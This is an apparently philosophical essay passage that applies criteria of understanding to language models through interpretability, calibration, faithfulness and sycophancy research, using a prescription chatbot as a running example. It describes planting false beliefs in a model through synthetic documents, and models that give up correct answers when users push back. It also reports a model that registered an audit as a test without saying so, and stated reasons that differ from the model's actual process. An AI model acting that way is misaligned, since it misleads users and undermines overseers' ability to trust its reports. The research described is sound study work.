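Someone who holds an ability-based account can accept all these replies, because they don't show that understanding *consists in* anything internal. On that account, a circuit is evidence of what a system can do, just as anyone who reads EQUATION's formula can tell that it will handle 2.5 seconds. Barman and colleagues could therefore be right about what understanding is and still have good reason to look inside the model, especially when the system has to handle cases unlike any they could test.

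When nobody can inspect a model's internals, behavioral tests can still give hints about depth and hold. Queloz and Beckmann suggest trying difficult new cases, changing wording that shouldn't matter, and changing details that should. For example, a diagnosis that changes when only the patient's name changes is being affected by something other than medicine.

### How far the methods reach

Most well-understood circuits come from small or old models, and even those are not completely understood. To trace the preeclampsia answer, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with units that are easier to interpret. They then reduced a graph with millions of connections to one that a person could read. The imitation is approximate, and whatever it misses ends up in error terms that nobody can interpret.

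Researchers can also give features the wrong names. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a "God" feature that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. It adds that different teams got different feature maps from the same model.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that a judgement about one kind of task doesn't require a complete account of the model. They also see no reason to assume that larger models rely more on memorization. A larger network has room to form circuits for rare tasks, whereas a smaller one tends to form circuits for common tasks instead. This makes it plausible that the largest models have sound circuitry for many tasks, but it doesn't show that they have it for any particular task, or that they use it.

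*The Story So Far* describes some of Anthropic's more recent work on Claude, in which researchers can still establish individual steps in the model's computation. Asking Claude for the currency of the country containing the Eiffel Tower activated the concept of France, although the word "France" appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced France with China inside the model, the answer changed to China's currency.

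The leading teams have nevertheless become less ambitious. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to more immediate safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to explain all of a model's mechanisms, but that has proved difficult, and the team now favors work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

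One reason for the change is that the newest models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A written explanation from such a model is therefore less informative about how it reached its answer. Internal evidence is needed more as a result, although hope of a complete account is fading.

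Some of the newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another copy to reconstruct the state from the description. A close reconstruction shows that the description preserved a good deal of information about the state. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without saying so in its output.

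Nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true, though, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. A description of what a model represents also doesn't explain how the model uses it. A translation that mentions preeclampsia would suggest that the model had considered the disease, but it would take an intervention to show that doing so affected the answer. According to Lindsey, tools that read internal activity already support monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

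Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a more optimistic view in the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Researchers usually train a second network to separate a model's features because they believe that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata argues that this belief came largely from misreading early evidence.

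*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This figure may be compatible with the earlier one, because the two measure different things. Someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce a diagnosis.

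In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected single neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

A company with a system like Utah's prescription chatbot can't yet fully explain how its model reasons about drugs, but its researchers could test what a particular refusal depends on. Suppose the model refuses to renew a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer. The researchers could look for the model's representation of the ulcer, suppress it, and see whether the model then renews the prescription. If it did, they would have evidence that the refusal depended on the ulcer and not on incidental wording. They would have to repeat the experiment for other patients and other ways of describing an ulcer, and outsiders could do it only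 if the company gave them access to the model's internals.

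## Commitment: whether the system relies on what it can state

Baumberger's criterion of commitment concerns whether someone who has a theory also relies on it. A physics student may apply Newton's laws correctly in an exam, then tell a friend the next day that a sliding box stops because its push has worn off. She can use Newton's theory, and the theory fits the facts, but outside the exam she relies on a different one. Something similar can happen in a language model, where a sound mechanism has to compete with others to determine the answer.

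### Belief and acceptance

Baumberger uses a distinction between belief and acceptance, drawn by the philosopher L. J. Cohen in 1992, rather than describing the student's attitude to Newton's laws as a matter of belief. In Cohen's terms, a person *believes* a claim if they are disposed to feel that it is true when the subject comes up, and *accepts* it if they adopt a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. A defense lawyer can accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent while privately believing that he is guilty.

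Scientists need acceptance rather than belief because they know that many of their best models are false. Nobody who uses the pendulum formula believes that pendulums swing without air resistance. Many diagrams and graphs also can't be believed, because they are neither true nor false. People usually can't choose what to believe, but a scientist can decide whether to use a model, and for which purposes. Unlike Cohen, Baumberger allows acceptance to come in degrees.

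He still doesn't count stronger commitment as better understanding. He says little to defend this, but one possible reason is that stronger commitment can do harm. If one scientist would give up a flawed climate model after a single bad forecast and another only after ten, the second will take longer to notice the flaw.

The student is a harder case, because most people would say her understanding of motion had improved if she started using Newton's laws on Saturdays too. "Degree of commitment" can mean how firmly someone keeps to a theory under pressure, or how regularly she uses it where it applies. Baumberger's view is convincing for firmness and less so for regularity. Queloz and Beckmann's notion of hold measures regularity, and they do treat it as part of how well a model understands. Baumberger could answer that the student has become better at recognizing where the laws apply, which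 would be an improvement in grasp.

### The scientist who distrusted the right model

In 2017, Wilkenfeld described a case that seems to show understanding without commitment. Richard, an established scientist, develops a detailed and entirely correct model of why the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, based on the failure of its O-rings (rubber seals in a booster rocket). Before he can go public, a cover-up misleads him. He now thinks explanations based on his model have only about a 30% chance of being right, and he stops using them.

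Wilkenfeld's case was aimed at the view that understanding requires belief. Baumberger considers whether it also counts against the view that understanding requires acceptance. He replies that the case confuses the claim that the explosion is *understandable* in terms of Richard's model with the claim that *Richard understands* it in those terms. The first claim is about the model, and the second doesn't follow from it. The people who do understand the explosion this way are those whom the cover-up never reached and who would use the model to explain what happened.

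This seems to fit how one would treat Richard's advice. If NASA asked him whether to launch another shuttle on a freezing morning, he might well approve it, even though his own model implies that the seals are a danger. He could still say what would follow *if* the model were correct, but a historian can do the same with phlogiston theory without believing it.

The case can't show that commitment is necessary, though, because the cover-up has also damaged Richard's justification. He has misleading but apparently strong evidence against his model. Baumberger admits that such examples usually have this problem.

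### Four standards for a belief-like representation

An AI counterpart of Richard would contain an accurate theory but base its answers on something else. An evaluator has to know what it means for a machine to rely on a theory to recognize such a system. Baumberger's view of commitment as a policy at least allows that a machine could be committed to a theory.

The most careful proposal for language models is about belief. Economists can find out what a person believes by offering her a choice of bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that a language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. They suggest looking inside the model for a marker of truth that distinguishes true claims from false ones and helps to determine what the model writes. They set four standards for such a marker, each a matter of degree.

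| Standard | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marker is right about settled facts that the model should know | Train a probe to read the marker from some statements, then check it on others |
| Coherence | The marker respects logic and treats equivalent claims alike | Compare "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | The same marker works across subjects | Train a probe on statements about cities and try it on statements about numbers |
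| Use | The model's answers depend on the marker | Switch the marker from true to false and see whether the answers change accordingly |

No standard is enough by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein tested other researchers' probes, which had seemed to detect truth very accurately on sentences without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence has a similar weakness, since a marker for "most Westerners believe this" could be fairly coherent too. On uniformity, some evidence suggests that models mark truth differently even in closely related groups of sentences.

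Use is the standard closest to commitment. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, it is raining, and a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true toward false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, its first answer probably depended on that representation. Such tests are harder to design for belief than for grammar, because a belief affects answers only in combination with other things. A model trying to deceive someone would also do better with accurate beliefs.

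The other standards fit belief better than acceptance. Baumberger classes accuracy under fit with the facts. A model could also mark the pendulum formula as not strictly true and still calculate with it, as physicists do. A probe for truth could therefore miss what the model relies on.

### Planting false facts

It is hard to tell whether a system relies on a true claim, because many other things it has learned could lead to the same answer. A false claim planted by researchers is easier to trace. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news events to gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

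They compared three ways of planting a claim. The first was a persuasive prompt. The second was to edit the parts of the network that seem to store the relevant fact. The third was to train the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 documents, such as articles and textbooks, that another model had written as if the claim were true.

Slocum and colleagues then measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

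- **Use in distant contexts.** One false claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers asked for things that depend on it indirectly, such as software for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Survival under challenge.** They told the model that its recent training included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against it for four rounds.
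- **Internal resemblance to ordinary knowledge.** They used probes to check whether the model represented the claim in the way it represents true statements.

| Measure | Prompt | Direct editing | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in distant contexts | Mostly yes | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Survival under challenge | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes, except for some of the most absurd claims |
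| Resemblance, by an ordinary probe | Mostly yes | Mostly no | Yes, except for the most absurd claims |
| Resemblance, by a stricter probe | Mostly no | Mostly no | Only for the most plausible claims |

For the stricter probe, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model. They trained the probe to tell true from false on every topic except the one they were testing. The probe detected most of the false claims. But among those planted by training on documents, it missed all the invented events from after the model's knowledge cutoff (when its original training data ended) and three of the five from before the cutoff.

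Slocum and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers. Asking it for up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning had almost no effect on the planted claims. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

The gravity result is the most interesting one for commitment because the AI model used a false inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated it. A climate scientist also uses models that she would call false, but she knows what each is good for. The AI model used the inverse-cube law in calculations that the law gets wrong, since doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter, not an eighth. So using a theory that one would reject on reflection counts as accepting it only if one uses it for purposes it suits.

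*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a weaker effect. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed models' sentiment when the questions were directly about those subjects, but not their behavior on related tasks. The subjects may explain the difference, since software for an oven has to specify a temperature, while an opinion about the gig economy often has no definite consequence for a task. In both studies, a model's direct answers were an unreliable guide to what it relied on elsewhere.

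These experiments concern only commitment. A model that applies the 450°F rule everywhere and defends it against all criticism understands baking less well than one that drops the rule when challenged. This supports Baumberger's decision not to count firmness as a merit.

### Correct answers under pressure

Users often object to correct answers, and models are prone to *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a correct answer when the user has offered no new information from correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Only the first counts against commitment. A model that never changed its answers would avoid this fault, but it also couldn't correct its mistakes when a user gave it evidence.

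The first kind is common. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), users' false claims led models to reverse 13% to 27.5% of their initially correct judgements, depending on the model. Even a neutral "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models gave up correct answers 42% and 43% of the time, but corrected wrong answers only 12.5% and 14% of the time.

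Rates like these don't explain why a model changes its answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, investigated this with about 760,000 short conversations and eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each conversation, a model answered a question, the user objected in one sentence, and the model answered again. The researchers also ran every conversation without the objection, because models change some of their answers anyway. The difference between the two versions is the effect of the objection.

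Six of the models also did arithmetic problems. Each problem described a small program that updates two counters over many rounds, and the model had to say whether one counter would end above a certain number. Since there are only two options, every changed answer is either a correction or a new mistake. If two models each start with 80 correct out of 100 and change 20 of their answers, one could finish with 100 correct and the other with 60.

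Huang and Zhang found real models that differed in this way. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its wrong answers more often than its correct ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed its correct answers more often, by 16.5 points. Sonnet usually redid the calculation. It showed numerical work in 15% of its replies when there was no objection and in 70% to 91% after most kinds of polite objection, and roughly nine in ten replies with such work reached the correct answer. Haiku often changed its answer without showing any work, and it gave in to the user in 98% of the replies that showed none. In one case, it had correctly followed a program through 54 rounds, but after the objection it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong number.

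Commitment in Baumberger's sense is to a theory, not to every answer derived from it. Sonnet would change its answers but kept using arithmetic to work them out, as a climate scientist might rerun her model when a colleague doubts a result. Haiku gave up both the answer and the method. Counting changed answers would miss this difference and could make the better model look worse.

How firmly a model keeps to its answer also depends on the kind of objection. Huang and Zhang gave eleven models 240 moral questions, for which they assumed no correct answers. Stating the opposite opinion changed GPT-5 mini's verdict in an extra 38% of cases, while mildly questioning its answer did so in only 5%. For Haiku, the figures were 13% and 22%. Claude Opus 5's verdicts hardly changed. Nine of the models ran with their reasoning switched off or at a minimum, so some of them might change their verdicts less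 often in ordinary use.

Nobody has published such a test for Utah's prescription chatbot, but one would be easy to design. Suppose the chatbot declines to renew a blood thinner because the patient has an ulcer. It should still decline if she replies only that she is fairly sure the drug is safe, but if she says the ulcer has healed and her doctor has restarted the drug, it should reconsider, perhaps by passing the case to a doctor.

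### Systems that play many roles

A language model can write as a physicist in one conversation and as an astrologer in the next. One might object that such a system accepts nothing, because it has no theory of the planets of its own and uses whichever theory a person might hold that suits the text so far.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that a language model knows nothing because it only predicts the next word. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching it. Evolution selected people for having offspring, not for believing truths, yet people track the truth in many areas because it helps. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This answers the general argument, but a model that tracks the truth could still play roles in which it ignores the truth.

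A better reply is that acceptance requires only a stable disposition to use a theory for certain purposes, and role-play usually lacks that stability. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it answered direct questions as if it were, but did poorly at this once they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. In another test, they trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend. Once they removed that instruction, its answers no longer fit the claim. By contrast, training on documents that carried a warning that they were false still instilled all but the most absurd claims. Playing a role and relying on a claim therefore have different effects that a test can detect.

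The objection also matters less for a particular product. A company that sells a medical chatbot chooses the chatbot's instructions and so mostly fixes its role. The underlying model's ability to play a quack elsewhere is a problem only if a patient's message could make the chatbot play one.

If commitment requires only a stable disposition, LOOK-UP, the program that stores a table of falling distances, counts as fully committed because it always uses its table. This is harmless, because commitment doesn't improve understanding, and LOOK-UP still does badly on grasp. The requirement matters more for language models because they have learned many incompatible theories, and describing one well doesn't show that they use it.

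*A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* gives a reason to doubt that stable behavior could ever be enough. Stuart defines pragmatic understanding as a set of skills for achieving goals with something, such as a piano or a scientific theory. A skill is more than an ability, because people acquire it through deliberate practice and deserve credit for it. Anyone with good eyesight is able to see an X-ray, but a radiologist has the skill to find a tumor in it. To deserve credit, a person must be aware of what they are doing and control it. Stuart holds that current AI meets neither condition, and he concludes that AI can't have pragmatic understanding. Because he thinks grasping a scientific theory often takes skill, he also doubts that AI can have objectual understanding in many cases.

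Stuart's argument is about skill, but it would also apply to acceptance. Adopting a policy sounds like something one does intentionally, and a system that can't act intentionally couldn't adopt one. However, Stuart bases his claim that AI can't be responsible on what he takes to be the majority view among philosophers of AI, which he acknowledges is contentious. His conclusion also depends on treating understanding as a praiseworthy achievement. That makes sense when people are deciding who deserves credit for a discovery. But a patient with an ulcer needs the chatbot to act consistently on the danger of bleeding, and it makes no difference to her whether the chatbot deserves praise. She also needs someone to be responsible if it fails, but that can be the company or a doctor.

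## Justification: whether the system has good grounds for its answers

Justification, the last of Baumberger's criteria, concerns whether a system has good grounds for relying on a theory. A system can rely steadily on a theory, even a correct one, without such grounds. Philosophers usually treat a belief as justified when someone has good reason to think it true. Since scientists also rely on models they know to be partly false, Baumberger asks instead whether someone has good reason to rely on a theory for a given purpose. A theory's simplicity can therefore count in its favor, as well as its accuracy.

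Evaluators can easily confuse an AI system's grounds for its answer with their own grounds for believing it. An engineer who has checked every entry in LOOK-UP's table of falling distances has excellent grounds for trusting it, but LOOK-UP has no way to distinguish a correct entry from a misprint. A model may infer a diagnosis carefully from a patient's test results, while a doctor who sees only the diagnosis has little reason to believe it. Baumberger's criterion is about the system's grounds. A good track record, or a proof that a separate program has checked, gives people a reason to accept an answer regardless of how the system arrived at it.

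### Five dimensions

Baumberger lists five things that affect how justified someone is in relying on a theory. He doesn't say how to measure any of them in a machine, so the last column of this table extends his scheme.

| Dimension | For a climate scientist | What an evaluator could measure in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Her model is consistent and agrees with established physics | How often the system contradicts itself or the background theories it relies on elsewhere |
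| Evidence | The model's results match the available data | Whether answers change in the right way when the evidence changes |
| Other epistemic goals | The model is simple, precise, broad in scope or good at explaining | Whether the rules it states are simple and general, and whether its explanations help people predict new results |
| Self-assessment | She can judge for herself how well the model meets these standards | Whether its confidence matches its accuracy |
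| Reliability | Her way of evaluating models is unlikely to leave her with a bad one | Whether it arrives at a sound rule again on repeated runs and from different examples |

Confidence is only a rough substitute for self-assessment, because a system could be rightly confident in an answer without being able to identify what makes it correct.

How much each goal matters depends on the purpose. A model of the basic mechanisms of climate change should be simple, while one that forecasts a region's climate may have to be very complicated. Coherence matters in most contexts. Baumberger thinks a conflict with a background theory can seriously reduce or even destroy someone's understanding, but a theory unconnected to the rest of what she accepts may still provide some understanding. Since language models have learned many incompatible theories, an evaluator should count only conflicts with theories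 the language model relies on.

Baumberger isn't sure that every improvement in justification improves understanding. If one climate model has more data behind it only because its rival includes processes that are hard to observe, he finds it unclear whether the scientist who uses the first model understands the climate better.

### Whether answers follow the evidence

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), Zhang and Li tested whether AI agents' answers depend on the data they analyze. They used 18 questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, they edited the data files to remove the evidence for the correct answer, or to reverse it so that it supported a different answer. They confirmed each edit with a statistic chosen in advance. An agent that relies on the data should change or qualify its answer when the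 evidence is removed, and switch to the new answer when the evidence is reversed.

Agents based on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data at all. They passed only 41% of the time on the full test, which required a correct original answer and a suitable response to both kinds of edit. In one run, the researchers deleted PECAM1, a gene that marks the cells lining blood vessels, and asked which gene marks those cells. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and this answer earned full marks under the benchmark's official scoring.

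The agent did have some grounds for its answer, since PECAM1 is the textbook answer. A biologist whose data contradicted a textbook might also suspect a labeling error before she doubted the textbook. But the questions were about these particular data, and the agents often noticed a change without acting on it. When the researchers hid the gene names on ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, so they had probably relied on remembered facts about the genes instead. With only eighteen questions, though, the exact percentages could easily shift in a larger sample.

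Reading a complete record of the agent's analysis wouldn't solve the problem because, as Zhang and Li point out, for any record there could be two agents that behave identically on the original data but differently once the data change. An evaluator has to change the data to find out which of the two she has.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents use evidence over a whole investigation. The researchers collected more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains and had a model label the steps in the agents' written reasoning, such as forming a hypothesis, testing it or updating a belief. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered evidence and then didn't use it. The agent revised a belief because of a contradictory result in only 26% of the records. The researchers conclude that the way such agents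 produce their results can't justify those results.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) on routine procedures, where there may be little to revise, and less often (60%) when they had to test hypotheses. They may also have used evidence without writing that they did. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, date from 2024 and 2025. Still, 60% is high for tasks that consist of weighing evidence.

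*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a possible remedy, a procedure that makes an agent attach evidence to every change of belief. An ordinary planning agent in the paper spent 83% of its steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. The procedure produces a much better record, but the recorded evidence may not be what changed the agent's answer.

### Right answers from wrong rules

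In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection and state the rule behind each answer. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are based on 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, with one number for each color, while people had seen them as pictures.

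The researchers sorted the rules into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples. The last four columns below cover only the puzzles the solver got right.

| Solver | Puzzles right | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
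| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

By accuracy, o3 did slightly better than people, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% of theirs. (The human figure rises to 9% if one leaves out the rules that nobody could classify.)

One puzzle required finding the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 instead chose the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Shapes low in a stack are partly covered, so this rule worked for every example and would have worked for the other test grids too. The rule could fail if the top shape were a hollow ring, which also fills little of its rectangle.

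Claude's rule fit the evidence as well as the intended rule did. The intended rule is better because it is simpler and covers more cases, which is why Baumberger's list needs criteria beyond agreement with the data. A benchmark that scores only the final grid can't distinguish the two rules unless it includes a case where they produce different grids.

Beger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is weak in one respect, because nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts if they saw tables of numbers. Some of the models' unintended rules depended on which color had the larger number, a pattern that isn't visible in a picture.

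Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. When given pictures, o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but the correct grid for only 29%. It often misread the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place.

In a larger study of newer models, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles and increased the number of test grids per puzzle to ten. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The models could have used wrong rules or made mistakes in applying good ones. A model that always found the right rule and applied it correctly 95% of the time would complete all ten grids on only about 60% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues didn't score stated rules. They also tested only models that anyone can download, so their results provide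 little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Beger and colleagues treat a model's stated rule as reasonable evidence of how it solved the puzzle, because the rule matched the model's grid in more than 90% of cases. But a rule can match an answer that a different process produced. For example, Claude explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which was consistent with its answer but was not the method it had used.

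Researchers call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a *faithful* explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning the model used. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has the true explanations to compare with. A common substitute is to test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model's explanation for rejecting a loan application is the applicant's income, an observer should be able to guess what the model would do if the income were higher.

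*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports such a test, with other models as the observers. Every model's explanations made the observers' predictions more accurate, by 4 to 11 percentage points. With explanations from the best models, the observers got right about a third of the predictions they would otherwise have got wrong. Very weak models gave less faithful explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models weren't consistently better. More reasoning helped only a little.

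This is good evidence that explanations carry information about a model's behavior, but weaker evidence that they describe the process behind an answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would help an observer predict its answers to other sums, because the method it describes and the method it uses both usually give the correct total. Most of the observers' errors also remained uncorrected.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. Asking for an explanation can itself change the answer. A test that runs each question once may therefore mistake random variation for unfaithfulness in an explanation, or miss real unfaithfulness.

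A faithful explanation can still be bad if the model's actual reasons are poor. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help to predict outcomes in the world rather than the model's behavior. In one of their studies, DeepSeek V4 Pro explained how a planned change to a program that classifies chemicals as toxic would affect the program's performance. The model then forecast the result, with or without the explanation. The average error was almost the same, 0.0204 with the explanation and 0.0206 without, on a performance scale from 0 to 1.

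Repeated forecasts agreed much more closely when they included the explanation, so the explanations would have seemed useful to someone judging them by consistency. In a separate check, an explanation that the researchers wrote did reduce the error, so the method can detect a helpful explanation.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap on a larger scale. Models often identified plausible mechanisms behind future scientific advances, but they correctly predicted whether an advance would occur only 44% to 53% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Whether an advance occurs also depends on funding and luck, so a scientist who understood the mechanism well might not do much better.

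### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A system is *well calibrated* if its answers are right about 70% of the time when it gives its confidence as 70%, and likewise for other levels. Good self-assessment also requires its confidence to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that got 60% of questions right and always gave its confidence as 60% would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings wouldn't help anyone pick out the correct answers.

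*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen the results. One question was which of several chemicals would best protect marine worm larvae during freezing, and the experiment found that they all worked equally well. Fifteen models and a group of specialists answered, and rated from 1 to 5 their confidence and how feasible it was to predict the result without doing the experiment.

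The models got 14% to 26% of the questions right and the specialists about 20%, so neither group predicted well. But the specialists knew which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

The models' confidence also stayed roughly the same when Sehwag and colleagues gave them background facts that experts had selected, even though accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average. A scientist who learned something relevant to her prediction would normally become either more or less sure of it.

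The newest models in that test were from late 2025, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Other tests show that calibration has improved since, though not in every new model. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model of the same generation, had a gap of 34 points. A human tester had a smaller gap than any of the models.

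Even strong models can be overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In one condition, those answers had an average confidence of 98.5% but were right 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely, which made them more useful for finding doubtful answers.

Reasoning through a problem doesn't always make a model's confidence more accurate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they worked on a problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 34 to 47 percentage points, and the chance that it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 77% to 70%. A long chain of reasoning may make an answer look better supported than it is.

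The strongest models of late 2026 have been tested on predicting experiments, but in a different field and without confidence ratings. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how 269 changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual results. All five models underestimated large effects. The models have some grounds for their predictions, but the study doesn't show whether they can tell their good predictions from their bad ones.

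Utah's prescription chatbot has to pass doubtful cases to a doctor, so it needs to be less confident about its wrong decisions than about its right ones. Otherwise, the patients who most need a doctor might never reach one.

### Luck, and whether understanding needs justification

Some philosophers deny that understanding requires justification. Finnur Dellsén argues that people can understand something through a theory they have too little evidence for, or even one their evidence counts against. Alison Hills holds that someone can come to understand something by luck. Wilkenfeld's Richard, who had the right model of the *Challenger* explosion until a cover-up misled him, is a similar case.

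Einstein's work on Brownian motion makes their view attractive. In 1905, he explained the random jiggling of tiny particles in water as the result of collisions with molecules, at a time when some leading scientists still doubted that molecules existed. It would be odd to say that he understood nothing about the jiggling until experiments convinced the doubters a few years later.

Baumberger can agree, because justification is one of his scales and not a requirement. To show that better justification still improves understanding, he compares two climate scientists who use the same model equally well. One relies on her colleagues' word that the model is accurate, while the other can check this for herself. He thinks the second clearly understands the climate better.

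This comparison separates justification from grasp less cleanly than Baumberger suggests, because he also counts a sense of a theory's limits as part of grasp. A scientist who can check a model herself probably has a better sense of its limits, so her advantage may come from grasp instead of justification. In a more convincing example of his, both scientists can check the model, but only one can rule out a false rival that might easily have seemed just as good. The other has the right model partly by luck, which Baumberger thinks lowers the degree of her understanding but doesn't eliminate it.

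An AI system could also learn the right rule by luck. Suppose two companies train models on old prescription records in which every patient with a bleeding ulcer had also been in the hospital. Both models learn to rule out blood thinners for patients with ulcers. One company included extra cases that separate ulcers from hospital stays, so its model was very likely to learn the right rule. The other company didn't, and most of its training runs would have produced a model that rules out blood thinners for anyone who has recently been in the hospital. Even if the two models gave identical answers, the second would understand the drug less well on Baumberger's account, because it learned the right rule by luck.

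This difference may seem unimportant to a patient, because a model keeps its rule until someone changes the model, however it got the rule. It matters more to the company, because the next version may learn the hospital rule. Luck matters most when a system forms a new theory each time someone uses it, as the models did with the grid puzzles. When Beger and colleagues gave three models the same 48 test grids three times, the stated rule fell into the same category on all three runs in only 54% to 56% of cases. A model that finds the intended rule once may therefore take a shortcut the next time it gets the same puzzle.

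## How context sets the threshold and weighs the criteria

A medical board that has a chatbot's results on grasp, fit, commitment and justification still has to decide, yes or no, whether the chatbot understands the drugs whose prescriptions it renews. Baumberger holds that context determines how well someone must meet these criteria for a plain "yes" to be correct.

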